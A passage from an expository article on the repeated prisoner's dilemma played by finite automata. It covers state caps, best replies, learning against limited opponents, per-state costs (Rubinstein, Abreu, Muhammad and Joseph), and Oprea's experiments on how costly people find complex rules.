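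CAPRI is also strict with partners that don't follow its rules. If it plays tit for tat and tit for tat defects by mistake, CAPRI punishes once and returns to cooperation, but by then tit for tat is retaliating for the punishment. CAPRI treats this as a new defection, and from the fourth round after the mistake both players defect until CAPRI cooperates by mistake. CAPRI never earns less than its opponent, but a calculation from its published table gives each player a long-run average of 2 in this pairing, less than the 2.25 that two tit for tats earn.

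In the public-goods game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma for several players, a friendly rival must remember at least as many rounds as there are players. For three players, Murase and Baek reduced tables of 512 entries to machines with 10 to 14 states. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends CAPRI's rules to n players, using a memory of 2n − 1 rounds. According to the paper, the rules may need changes to sustain cooperation in a large group unless the error rate is vanishingly small.

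## Limits on the number of states

Remembering more rounds helps players recover from mistakes, but it also gives them more ways to exploit each other. Some profitable defections take many states to time correctly, so a cap on the number of states rules them out, most clearly when both players know the game's length.

### Counting to the last round

In a game of exactly N rounds, cooperation unravels from the last round back to the first. The argument starts with a player who could cooperate for N − 1 rounds and then defect in the last, which takes a finite machine many states.

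Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger. As long as the machine cooperates, its only input is C, so each state leads to one fixed next state. If the machine entered the same cooperating state twice, it would loop forever and never defect. To defect for the first time in round t, it therefore needs t − 1 different cooperating states and one defecting state, or t states in all.

After the first defection, grim trigger defects for the rest of the match, and the machine does best to defect as well. Its total is 3(t − 1) + 5 + (N − t). These are the totals in a game of 100 rounds:

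| First defection | States needed | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1 | 300 |
| Round 100 | 100 | 302 |
| Round 99 | 99 | 300 |
| Round 98 | 98 | 298 |
| Round 50 | 50 | 202 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 104 |

A machine playing against a grim trigger over N rounds can do better than steady cooperation only by waiting until the last round to defect, which takes N states. With at most N − 1 states, the most it can earn by defecting is 3(N − 2) + 5 + 1 = 3N, the same as it earns by cooperating. In the 100-round game, two grim triggers are therefore a Nash equilibrium if neither player may use more than 99 states, and they cooperate in every round.

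*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the simplest case of an idea that Neyman published in 1985. Each machine has at most k states, with 2 ≤ k < N, where N is the number of rounds. The lower limit matters because a machine with one state can only always cooperate or always defect, and always defecting is then strictly dominant. Two states are enough to threaten retaliation.

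The exact limit on the number of states depends on the payoffs. If T were 5.5 instead of 5, defecting in round 99 would earn 300.5, so the limit would have to be 98 or lower.

The largest cap that sustains cooperation also depends on how the opponent punishes. Against tit for tat, a player can defect once in the middle of the match, cooperate while tit for tat retaliates, and return to mutual cooperation, losing only 1 point. The retaliation is a new input, which can send the machine back to the start of its count. In a 100-round game, a machine with 49 cooperating states and one defecting state can defect in round 49 and again in round 100. It earns 48 × 3 + 5 + 0 + 49 × 3 + 5 = 301 points. With fewer than 50 states, no machine can earn more against tit for tat than the 300 points from constant cooperation. Two tit for tats are therefore an equilibrium only if the cap is 49 or lower, while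 two grim triggers are an equilibrium with a cap as high as 99.

A cap on states makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two always-defect machines remain an equilibrium under any cap. The grim trigger equilibrium also fails if one player can count to N. With N = 100, that player would defect in round 100. The other, with 99 states, would then earn 300 by defecting from round 99 but only 297 by cooperating throughout, so cooperation would start to unravel again.

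### Caps far above the length of the game

Neyman's original paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), covers much larger caps. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, for any whole number k, if the game is long enough and both players' caps lie between N^(1/k) and N^k, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. For k = 10, the average is above 2.9, and the caps in a game of a million rounds could be anywhere from 4 states to 10^60, if a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply.

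A machine with N² states can easily count to N, so the equilibrium has to use up the machine's states on another task. Neyman's players choose their machines at random and open the match by exchanging messages coded as sequences of cooperation and defection. Each player has to confirm the other's message, and a player who gets it wrong faces defection for the rest of the match.

The idea is easier to follow in a simplified game where players can attach a message to each move. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, each machine can have up to 1,002 states, and each player can choose from 1,000 messages.

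1. In round 1 each player cooperates and sends a message chosen at random.
2. From round 2 on, each player cooperates and repeats the other's message in every round.
3. If the other player fails to repeat the message correctly, a player defects from then on.

The machine needs one state for round 1, one for each of the 1,000 messages it might have to repeat, and one for defecting, which uses all 1,002 states. To defect in round 100 after one particular message, it would need about 100 states for that message instead of one, so it could no longer repeat almost 100 of the others. It would gain 2 points with a probability of one in a thousand, or 0.002 points on average. With a probability of almost one in ten, it would receive one of the messages it could no longer repeat and lose nearly 200 points, for an average loss of about 19 points. Defecting in the last round would therefore lower the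 machine's average score, even though the cap is ten times the number of states needed to count to 100.

In Neyman's version, ten moves can encode 1,024 messages. Signalling leaves fewer rounds for mutual cooperation, which helps explain why the players average slightly less than 3.

Later results relaxed the conditions. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that near-complete cooperation needs a limit on only one of the two machines. As Neyman restates the condition, the smaller cap must grow with the number of rounds, N, but its logarithm must become negligible compared with N. Caps of N^5 or 2^√N meet this condition, but a cap of 2^N doesn't. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, proved more generally that if both caps are large and at least one grows more slowly than exponentially in N, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach those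 of the infinitely repeated game. Limits on memory therefore undo the argument that works backward from the last round, but they still allow a wide range of outcomes.

This effect disappears when machines can have exponentially many states. A machine with a separate state for every possible record of the opponent's moves can play any strategy. For 100 rounds it needs 2^100 − 1 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Once both players can use machines of this size, the cap rules out no strategy and both defect in every round.

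Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, replaced automata with Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite set of states and an unlimited tape to write on. Cooperation remains possible in equilibrium when the size of these machines is limited. A small Turing machine can count very far by keeping the round number on its tape, but only finitely many machines have a given number of states and tape symbols. Against an opponent who always cooperates, each of them either never defects or first defects in a fixed round. If the number of rounds, N, is larger than all of those fixed rounds, no machine can time its first defection for round N unless N is written on its tape beforehand. Two grim triggers are then in equilibrium again.

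Cooperation is also possible when the players use different kinds of machine. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and chooses its move according to whether the sum passes a threshold. Each kind of machine can play some strategies that the other can't, but cooperation in almost all rounds can still be an equilibrium, even when the automaton has more states than the game has rounds.

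These results don't explain very well why people cooperate in experiments. People can count to ten, so a cap below N can't be the reason they cooperate in a ten-round game. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) finds the equilibria for larger caps an unsatisfactory explanation because they rely on elaborate strategies and large automata. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that these equilibria work by "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that following it takes all of the machine's capacity, and that such a pattern collapses if players make mistakes. In the message game above, one wrong signal would end cooperation for good. The theorems also don't show that players would reach the cooperative equilibrium.

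### The best reply to a known machine

In a game of N rounds, the best reply to grim trigger needs N states, although grim trigger has only two. In the infinitely repeated game with average payoffs, a best reply never needs more states than the opponent has. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein proved this in 1988. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) gives a short proof that treats the opponent's machine as a map.

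A map of the opponent's machine has a point for each state. Two arrows leave each point, one for each move the player can make, and each arrow is labeled with the payoff the player earns that round. A reply to the machine is a route through the map. Because only the long-run average counts, the player needs to find the reachable loop with the highest average payoff.

Tit for two tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. It needs three states, labeled calm, warned and punishing in the table.

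| Opponent's state | Opponent's move | Player cooperates | Player defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm (start) | C | earns 3, goes to calm | earns 5, goes to warned |
| Warned | C | earns 3, goes to calm | earns 5, goes to punishing |
| Punishing | D | earns 0, goes to calm | earns 1, goes to punishing |

The map has four loops that pass through no state twice:

- cooperating in calm, which averages 3;
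- defecting in calm and cooperating in warned, which averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4;
- defecting in calm and in warned, then cooperating in punishing, which averages (5 + 5 + 0)/3 = 3.33;
- defecting in punishing, which averages 1.

Alternating between defection and cooperation earns the highest possible long-run average against tit for two tats, and a machine with two states can do it. Tester, the program that exploited tit for two tats in Axelrod's second tournament, alternates this way after its opening moves.

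More complicated plans can't do better. Any finite reply eventually repeats a fixed sequence of moves, which always breaks down into simple loops, and a mixture of loops can't average more than the best loop in it. For example, repeating D, C, D, D, C combines the second and third loops above. It earns 5 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 0 = 18 points in five rounds, an average of 3.6, which lies between the averages of those two loops.

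The player's best route through the opponent's states takes the shortest path to the best loop and then repeats that loop forever. It visits each state at most once before it starts to repeat, so the player needs at most as many states as the opponent.

In an infinitely repeated game, payoffs earned before play settles into a loop don't affect the average. A player can earn 5 only once by defecting against grim trigger, because grim trigger never cooperates again. Always cooperating, which takes one state, is therefore a best reply. In a game known to last N rounds, every payoff counts and the player has to know when the last round comes, so a best reply to grim trigger can require N states.

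For some opponents, the best reply needs as many states as the opponent has. One example is a version of Fortnow and Whang's combination lock that has n states and opens after n − 1 cooperations in a row. Once open, it cooperates as long as the player defects, and it closes again if the player cooperates. The best reply cooperates n − 1 times and then defects forever, for an average payoff of 5. The lock always defects until it opens, so the player's machine needs n − 1 cooperating states to count the rounds, as in the game with a known last round, and one defecting state.

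A player who knows which machine it faces gains nothing from having more states than that machine. Extra states are useful when a player doesn't know its opponent in advance. This fits Wolfram's tournaments, in which larger machines earned more against a varied field of small ones.

The result relies on the opponent being a finite automaton. According to *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, Megiddo and Wigderson showed that in a finite game, one Turing machine can easily compute the best reply to another. For the infinitely repeated game, however, *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves that some Turing machines have no best reply that any Turing machine can play.

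In an extreme example, Fortnow and Whang construct an opponent that runs quickly and repeatedly checks whether some computer program would have produced the player's earlier moves. It tests the programs one after another, in phases that are each as long as all the earlier phases together. If a program matches the player's move in the relevant round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. A player who follows any program fails such a test infinitely often. Each time, with T = 4 as in their version, the player's average payoff falls to at most (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. A player who always made the opposite move to the tested program's would average 4, but no computer program can do this.

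Some fast-running opponents have no best reply, computable or not. One such opponent offers a reward that grows the longer the player waits, and gives it only once the player stops waiting. Whenever the player stops, waiting longer would have earned more, but a player who waits forever earns nothing.

### An unlimited player against a limited one

If the opponent is an unknown machine, the player first has to find out how it works. As Gilboa and Samet proved, an unlimited player can do this well enough to have a dominant strategy against connected automata, which can get from any state to any other. One way to build such a strategy is as follows:

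1. List all finite machines in order of size, and take the first one that fits every move the opponent has made so far.
2. Find the best loop against that machine and follow it for a while.
3. Interrupt the loop with a sequence of test moves that would expose a wrong guess. If the opponent makes an unexpected move at any point, go back to step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a longer stretch of loop each time, so that the tests take up a smaller and smaller share of the match.

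Only finitely many machines come before the right one on the list, so the player makes only finitely many wrong guesses. Since the player can recover from any mistake against a connected machine, they get the same long-run average payoff as someone who knew the machine from the start.

Grim trigger is not connected, and the test defection in step 3 would permanently end cooperation with it. Without that test, however, the player would never learn that it can exploit an unconditional cooperator.

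To "blackmail" the unlimited player, as Gilboa and Samet put it, the weaker player can choose a machine to which the best adaptation is submission. This machine has four states and is connected:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (start) | C | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | D | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | D | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | D | 1 | 2 |

An opponent who always cooperates moves the four-state machine back and forth between states 1 and 4 and averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. One who defects in state 1 earns 5, but must then cooperate three times, for a payoff of 0 each time, to return the machine to state 1. This averages 5/4 = 1.25. Always defecting averages 1, and every other loop averages less. The unlimited player therefore learns how the machine works and then cooperates forever, averaging 1.5 while the machine averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4. Larger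 machines that cooperate only slightly more than a third of the time can push their own average towards 4.33 and the unlimited player's towards 1.

The blackmail works because the weaker player can predict that the unlimited player will adapt. The unlimited player could therefore gain by being unable to adapt. If it could bind itself to grim trigger in advance, the weaker player could do no better than cooperate, and both would average 3.

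### Machines that never forgive

Fortnow and Whang weaken the definition of dominance, rather than exclude machines like grim trigger, by allowing the player a "grace period" at the start of the match. A strategy is eventually optimal against an opponent if, after some number of rounds k, it earns at least as much as every strategy that made the same moves in those k rounds. It is eventually dominant if this holds against every opponent in a class, possibly with a different k for each.

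With this definition, they prove that a computer program can be eventually dominant against all finite automata, connected or not. The program first steers the opponent into a connected group of states that the opponent cannot leave. It then learns that group and exploits it as Gilboa and Samet describe.

The program can satisfy the weaker definition despite a large loss. Grim trigger's defecting state is the only one it cannot leave, so the program provokes it, defects forever and averages 1. A player who had cooperated throughout would have averaged 3. The program still counts as eventually optimal because the definition compares it only with strategies that made the same early moves and so provoked grim trigger too. Eventual dominance is a sensible standard for how well a player uses what it has learned, but it ignores the payoffs lost through learning. Against an opponent that may never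 forgive, that loss can matter more than anything that comes later.

Even when learning does no permanent harm, it can be very slow, since an opponent may need 2^(n−1) rounds to open a combination lock with n states. Fortnow and Whang show that this slowness comes from the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's move, a fast program can dominate all finite automata in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of n.

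In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can limit the player to a payoff of at most 1 per round by defecting, so a lock can keep the player's earnings low until the player finds the right sequence of moves. In matching pennies, a player who correctly predicts the opponent's next move scores 1 whichever move it is, so the opponent has no way to punish the player. Each wrong prediction also reveals something about the opponent's automaton.

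Fortnow and Whang's program plays a fixed sequence of moves and uses the replies to guess which state the opponent is in. For each set of replies, it builds a list of moves that win from there. When a listed move loses, two states must have given the same replies, so the program lengthens the fixed sequence to tell them apart. It does this at most n(n − 1)/2 times against an opponent with n states. Once one of the lists is long enough, its winning moves must contain a cycle, which the program then plays forever.

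### How much larger a machine must be to profit

Matching pennies also shows how much having more states helps when both players have limits. In this zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player who picks each move at random breaks even on average. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how many states a player needs to profit from an opponent limited to n states when both players may choose their machines at random.

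A large enough machine can win every round from some point on against any machine with n states. It starts by playing the moves that beat the first machine on a list of all machines with n states. If the opponent makes a move that the listed machine would not make, the larger machine switches to a block of states that beats another machine on the list. Each block needs at most n states, one for each state of the opponent, so 52 states are enough for the 26 distinct behaviours of two-state machines. Wolfram's ten-state machine also beats them all on average, though it need not win every round.

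The number of possible opponents grows so fast with n that this method soon becomes impractical. Neyman gives a construction with fewer states, in which the larger player needs somewhat more than 2^n when each player has two moves. That number is still exponential in n, and Ben-Porath's main theorem shows that if the larger cap is Q(n) and the logarithm of Q(n) becomes negligible compared with n, the larger player's advantage shrinks to zero as n grows. This covers any cap that is a fixed power of n, such as n².

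The smaller player can protect itself by choosing a sequence of n moves at random and repeating it forever, which takes n states. The larger machine starts each repetition in one of its Q(n) states. From any given starting state, it has to predict each new move before seeing it, so it will probably be right about half the time. It can do much better only if its predictions from one of those states happen to fit the sequence unusually well.

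Suppose n is 1,000 and the larger machine has a million states. From a given starting state, its chance of guessing at least 60% of the moves correctly is at most about two in a billion. The chance that it could do this from any of its million states is therefore at most about 0.2%. To follow every possible sequence reliably, it would need to distinguish about 2^1,000 sequences.

Ben-Porath notes that Ehud Lehrer found the same kind of threshold when the limit is on how many past rounds a player can remember. For zero-sum games with a known length of N rounds, Neyman conjectured that a player needs on the order of N/log N states to hold its own against an unlimited opponent, which is fewer than the N states needed to count to the last round.

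In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can protect itself without randomising, because always defect needs only one state and guarantees an average payoff of at least 1, however many states the opponent has. Ben-Porath extends the theorem to games that are not zero-sum. If both players' caps grow and neither cap is exponentially larger than the other, the equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game approach the full range allowed by the folk theorem.

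## When every state has a cost

A cap limits how many states a machine may have, but states within the cap don't reduce the player's payoff. If every state lowers the payoff slightly, the player has a reason to remove any state that doesn't help them earn more. The first state removed is usually the one that punishes defection, because two cooperating machines never use it.

### How the threat disappears

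Suppose two players use grim trigger, and each pays a cost λ per state, subtracted from the average payoff per round. Both earn 3 − 2λ, but the arrangement falls apart in three steps:

1. Neither machine ever defects, so neither enters its defecting state. One player replaces grim trigger with always cooperate, makes exactly the same moves as before and earns 3 − λ.
2. The other player now faces an opponent who never retaliates. Always defect also has one state, and it earns 5 − λ.
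3. The first player now earns 0 − λ and switches to always defect too. Both end up with 1 − λ.

Any positive λ, however small, is enough to start this process. The first step is the same for two tit for tats or two win-stay lose-shifts, because without mistakes neither copy ever leaves its starting state. When states are free, grim trigger protects a player against every possible defection. When states have a cost, the other player can gain by dropping its unused state, and the opponent can't see this change because it alters none of the player's moves.

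### Payoff first, size second

In the theory Rubinstein built on this observation, players compare machines by average payoff and use the number of states only to break ties. This amounts to an infinitely small penalty in every round for each state a player keeps, however rarely the machine enters it.

Rubinstein's solution, semi-perfect equilibrium, requires that neither player wants to replace its machine at any point along the path of play. A player can save the cost of a state by dropping it once the machine has passed through it for the last time, so every state must keep recurring.

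With the usual payoffs, only two kinds of outcome pass this test. Either both players always defect, or they take turns exploiting each other in a cycle that gives each an average above 1. Rubinstein worked with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, but the argument is the same:

1. *No state occurs twice in a cycle.* If one machine returned to a state partway through the cycle, the other player could repeat just one part of the cycle. That part would pay as much as the whole and take fewer states.
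2. *Both players change their moves at the same time.* Suppose one player cooperates for two rounds while the other cooperates and then defects. The first player is using two states just to count rounds. It could stay in one state and leave when the other player's move changes, a service that Rubinstein describes as "free". With two moves, the cycle can then contain either mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or the two kinds of exploitation, but not a mixture.
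3. *A cycle of mutual cooperation and mutual defection fails.* Every state of the opponent's machine belongs to the cycle, so the machine can only punish a player by jumping to another point in the cycle. Take the point from which a player's prospects are worst. The round before it must be mutual cooperation, since one more round of mutual defection would make the prospects at that earlier point worse still. A player who defects in that round gains 2 points, and no jump can leave it worse off than the point it was already heading for.

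The third step is a shortened form of Rubinstein's proof. For example, suppose two machines cooperate for two rounds, defect for one and repeat. Each player averages 7/3. A player who defects in the second cooperative round averages at least (3 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3, whichever state the opponent's machine moves to next.

Taking turns survives because the punishment uses a state that the machine needs anyway. Rubinstein (2021) calls the simplest version "Give and Take" in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*. Both players use the same two-state machine, but one starts in Take and the other in Give.

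| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take | D | Give | Take |
| Give | C | Take | Take |

Each player earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. If a player refuses to give, the opponent stays in Take, defecting until that player gives. Always defecting against this machine averages 1, and always cooperating averages 1.5. The turns can also be unequal. If one player takes in three rounds out of five, the averages are 3 and 2.

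Rubinstein sees a similarity to real life, where social institutions, organisations and human abilities decay or are discarded unless people use them regularly. In his model, players can still make threats, but only with states that they also use for another purpose.

### Punishing first and cooperating afterwards

Semi-perfect equilibrium assumes that players can rebuild their machines during the match. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player picks one machine for the whole match, and a state can be worth keeping even if the machine uses it only once. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) shows that players can then sustain steady cooperation again, as long as they go through the punishment at the start.

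Rubinstein illustrates this with a machine that has two states, Showoff and Cooperative. It starts in Showoff, where it defects, and moves to Cooperative only if the opponent defects too. In Cooperative it cooperates, and goes back to Showoff if the opponent defects. Two copies playing each other defect in the first round and cooperate from then on.

A player can no longer drop the punishing state without lowering its payoff. Always cooperate never gets the opponent out of Showoff, so it averages 0. With T = 4, as in Rubinstein's example, always defect averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 against this machine, less than the 3 from cooperation. With T = 5, as in Axelrod's payoffs, always defect averages 3, the same as cooperation, with one state fewer. Sustaining cooperation under Axelrod's payoffs therefore requires a longer show of punishment.

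The pair still fails the semi-perfect test. After the first round, Showoff is no longer needed, and either player could save a state by switching to always cooperate. The appropriate test depends on whether players can change their machines partway through. Rubinstein admits that replacing a machine is not a move in his game. Replacement appears only in the definition of the solution, so the model doesn't describe how an opponent would discover the change or respond to it.

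Even under the weaker Nash test, tiny costs rule out most outcomes. When states are free, the equilibrium pairs of average payoffs fill a region. Rubinstein and Abreu show that if players choose the smaller of two machines that earn the same, all equilibrium payoffs lie on two lines. On one line, both players earn the same amount, between 1 and 3. On the other, their averages add up to 5, as when they take turns exploiting each other. An agreement that gives one player 4 and the other 1.5, which the folk theorem allows, lies on neither line. Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a "striking discontinuity" because it happens however small the cost is.

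### Transitions, random machines and mistakes

Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, count a machine's transitions as well as its states toward its cost. The number of transitions measures how closely a player has to watch its opponent. In their model, players defect in every round.

The reason is the same as before, but applied to transitions instead of states. In the Cooperative state, Rubinstein's machine has one transition for a cooperating opponent and another for a defecting one. Two copies playing each other never use the second, so a player who is penalized for each transition removes it. The same happens in every other state, until each has only one next state whatever the opponent does. The machine then plays a fixed sequence of moves, and the best reply to a fixed sequence is to defect every round. Give and Take also fails because its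 threat depends on a transition that neither player uses.

Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, reach the opposite conclusion by letting players choose their machines at random. They subtract a cost c for each state, then let both c and the total cost of the machines shrink to zero. Any pair of payoffs the players can produce is then possible in equilibrium again, as long as each player gets more than 1.

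In their construction, the players first punish each other, as in Rubinstein and Abreu's equilibrium. They then play a long fixed sequence of moves, the "babbling phase", and finally settle into the cycle that produces the agreed payoffs. To save states, each machine reuses states from the babbling phase to run this cycle. A reused state has to accept two different moves from the opponent, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could sometimes defect in them without punishment. Because each player chooses its machine at random, the opponent doesn't know this. It could find out with a very large machine, but the extra states would cost more than it would gain by defecting.

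This argument needs both assumptions. If the number of states only breaks ties, a player can use the very large machine without lowering their payoff. If the opponent's choice is not random, the player has nothing to find out. Hernández and Solan don't know which payoffs are possible when players choose at random but the number of states only breaks ties. Their theorem also brings back the old problem that almost anything can be an equilibrium, including mutual defection.

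Mistakes can also make a punishing state worth its cost. Suppose T is 4, players misread 1% of moves, and both use win-stay lose-shift. Romero's formula gives each of them an average of 2.94. If one switches to always cooperate, the other will sooner or later misread a cooperation and defect. That defection earns 4, so the win-stay lose-shift player keeps defecting until it misreads another move. The player who always cooperates is exploited about half the time and averages 1.5. Switching to always defect gives a better average of 2.5, but this is still 0.44 less than win-stay lose-shift earns. Among machines with at most two states, two win-stay lose-shifts are therefore an equilibrium for any λ up to 0.44. Rarer mistakes raise this limit towards 0.5, because the long-run average does not depend on how long it takes for the first mistake to happen.

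Mistakes do not help tit for tat in this way, because always cooperate earns more against it than another tit for tat would, and uses one fewer state.

### How high the cost can go

An infinitely small cost shows which equilibria are fragile, but not how large the cost can get before the others fail too. Muhammad and Joseph answer this for a fixed cost λ per state. A player's utility is its long-run average payoff minus λ times the number of states in its machine.

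Any positive λ rules out some payoffs that are possible when λ = 0. Always defect guarantees a player at least 1 − λ, so a player who averages v per round will not keep more than 1 + (v − 1)/λ states. At λ = 0.1, a player who earns 3 a round will keep at most 21 states. Only finitely many machines fall within such a limit, so they produce only finitely many pairs of payoffs, whereas the folk theorem allows infinitely many.

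Muhammad and Joseph use a machine they call a password machine to find the highest cost at which steady cooperation survives. It defects for N rounds and then cooperates. It goes back to the start if the opponent cooperates during those N rounds or defects after them. Rubinstein's Showoff machine is the case N = 1.

Take N = 2 with the usual payoffs. Two copies defect twice and then cooperate forever, so each player earns 3 − 3λ. The proof that this is an equilibrium for small λ has three steps:

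1. *No machine of any size averages more than 3 against it.* A player can cooperate once the password machine does, which averages 3. It can defect instead and go through the password again, which averages (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.33. If it cooperates too early, the password machine never stops defecting and the player averages at most 1.
2. *A machine with only one or two states can't reach steady cooperation.* It would have to defect twice and then cooperate, and the opponent defects in both of the first two rounds. Counting rounds takes one state each, as in a game with a known last round, so the machine needs two defecting states and a third state to cooperate.
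3. *The best smaller machine is always defect.* It earns 2.33 − λ, so the password machine is at least as good if 3 − 3λ ≥ 2.33 − λ, which means that λ is at most 1/3.

For any N and any payoffs, the same steps give a limit of

g(N) = (N(R − P) − (T − R)) / (N(N + 1)).

A constant defector gains T − R each time the password machine cooperates, then loses R − P in each of the N punishing rounds. The numerator is its net loss over this loop of N + 1 rounds. Dividing by N + 1 gives the loss per round, and dividing that by N gives the loss per round for each state the defector saves.

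| Opening defections (N) | States | Always defect's average against it | Highest λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.67 | 0.267 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.36 | 0.164 |

A longer password punishes defectors more but takes more states. With these payoffs, two or three opening defections are best, and mutual cooperation survives up to λ = 1/3.

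Muhammad and Joseph also prove that no other machine can sustain cooperation at a higher cost. Their proof uses Rubinstein and Abreu's theorem about the structure of equilibrium machines. In any equilibrium that ends in steady cooperation, each machine needs only one state for the cooperative phase and passes through each of its other states once, at the beginning. When the opponent defects, each defecting state leads to the next state, so these states can't form a closed loop. A constant defector playing an n-state machine therefore meets a cooperating state at least once every n rounds and averages at least 1 + 4/n, the same average it earns against a password machine of that size.

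### Taking turns can outlast cooperation

With the usual payoffs, the Give and Take pair remains an equilibrium at higher costs, up to λ = 1. Each player earns 2.5 − 2λ, while switching to always cooperate would earn 1.5 − λ and switching to always defect would earn 1 − λ. The pair is also semi-perfect, because both machines keep using both states.

When λ is at most 1/3, players can cooperate steadily using the password machine or take turns using Give and Take, and the password machine earns them more. At λ = 0.3, it earns each player 2.1, compared with 1.9 for Give and Take and 0.7 for mutual defection. Above 1/3, steady cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, so players have to take turns to do better than mutual defection.

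This order depends on the temptation to defect. If T falls to 4 and the other payoffs are unchanged, both arrangements fail at λ = 0.5. With T = 3.5, mutual cooperation survives up to λ = 0.75, but Give and Take only up to 0.25. Defecting on a cooperator then yields only slightly more than mutual cooperation, so a player in Give and Take loses little by always cooperating, which also saves a state.

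These are the limits that Muhammad and Joseph prove, worked out for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Outcome | Nash equilibrium | Semi-perfect equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady mutual cooperation | possible up to λ = 1/3 | impossible at any positive λ |
| Give and Take | possible up to λ = 1 | possible up to λ = 1 |
| Anything except mutual defection | limit between 1 and 2 | limit between 1 and 1.5 |

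The upper bounds in the last row come from adding the two players' utilities. The players' payoffs add up to at most 6 a round on average, and any machines that do better than mutual defection have at least two states each, so the total utility is at most 6 − 4λ. Each player could guarantee itself 1 − λ by always defecting, so the total must be at least 2 − 2λ, and λ can't exceed 2. Semi-perfect play can't include steady cooperation, and players who take turns defecting average 5 in total, which lowers the bound to 1.5.

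Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that nothing outlasts the better of the two arrangements in a Nash equilibrium, and that nothing outlasts Give and Take in a semi-perfect equilibrium. They checked every pair of machines with up to two states and searched among machines with up to three, using five sets of payoffs. The results agreed with the conjecture, but they have not proved it for machines of every size.

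For the usual payoffs, a short calculation is enough to prove the conjecture. In equilibrium both machines have the same number of states, n, because a best reply never needs more states than the opponent has. The sum above then shows that (n − 1)λ is at most 2, so if λ is greater than 1, each machine has at most two states. Two-state machines can do better than mutual defection in only three ways:

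- steady cooperation, which fails above λ = 1/3;
- alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which averages 2, so that always defect does better once λ exceeds 1;
- taking turns, which averages 2.5, while always cooperate earns at least 1.5 with one state fewer, so this also fails above 1.

Both limits in the last row of the table are therefore exactly 1. For payoffs in general, the conjecture is still open.

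### What states cost people

The theory assumes that a rule with more states is more of a burden to follow. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, measured this burden in 275 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Participants followed rules such as "choose x until you see b, then switch to y". A computer showed them 20 random letters, one at a time, and after each one they typed the letter the rule required. Some of the rules had the same structure as prisoner's dilemma strategies, though the experiment did not mention the game. After trying 14 rules, participants stated the least they would accept to follow each one again instead of a trivial rule that paid $2 for typing the same letter every time. Someone who asked for at least $2.90 was willing to give up 90 cents to avoid the harder rule. The computer then drew a payment for the harder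 rule at random, so participants did best by stating their true minimum.

| Rule | States | Average amount given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same structure as grim trigger | 2 | $0.69 |
| Same structure as tit for tat | 2 | $1.00 |
| Switches only after three defections in total, returns after one cooperation | 4 | $1.23 |
| Four states that each do something different | 4 | $1.73 |
| Four states, but the same behaviour as tit for tat | 4 | $1.79 |

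On average, each additional state cost participants about 24 cents and each additional transition about 12 cents, which gives some support to Banks and Sundaram's decision to charge for transitions too. Rules like grim trigger, which end in a state that the player never leaves, were cheaper, and an extra state in them cost only about 10 cents. Costs varied widely between people, and about 17% of participants gave the same figure for every rule. Oprea found almost the same effects among people who made very few errors, so participants were mainly paying to avoid effort rather than the risk of losing money through a mistake.

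The λ implied by these dollar figures depends on how much a round is worth. Participants expected to follow the chosen rule for 200 choices (ten sets of 20 letters), so if the 24 cents are spread evenly, a state costs about 0.12 cents per choice. If each point is worth one cent, λ would be 0.12, well below the limit of 1/3 for mutual cooperation. At ten cents a point, it would be 0.012. Costs this small don't rule out cooperation, but they still make players drop a state that earns nothing.

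Practice also lowers the cost. After people had followed a difficult rule ten times, the amount they would give up to avoid it fell by about 48 cents, equivalent to the cost of two states. About half of this reduction disappeared when Oprea changed the letters but kept the rule's structure. A constant λ therefore probably overstates the cost in a long game that a player knows well.

There is some evidence that these costs influence which strategies people choose. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) gave people a series of choices between uncertain rewards, where the best procedure was moderately complex. Most used simpler procedures with fewer states, often earning less as a result. When a computer kept track of the states for them, they switched to the best procedure. In a 2014 experiment that Oprea cites, people cooperated less when the economist Jones altered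 the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperative strategies needed more states.

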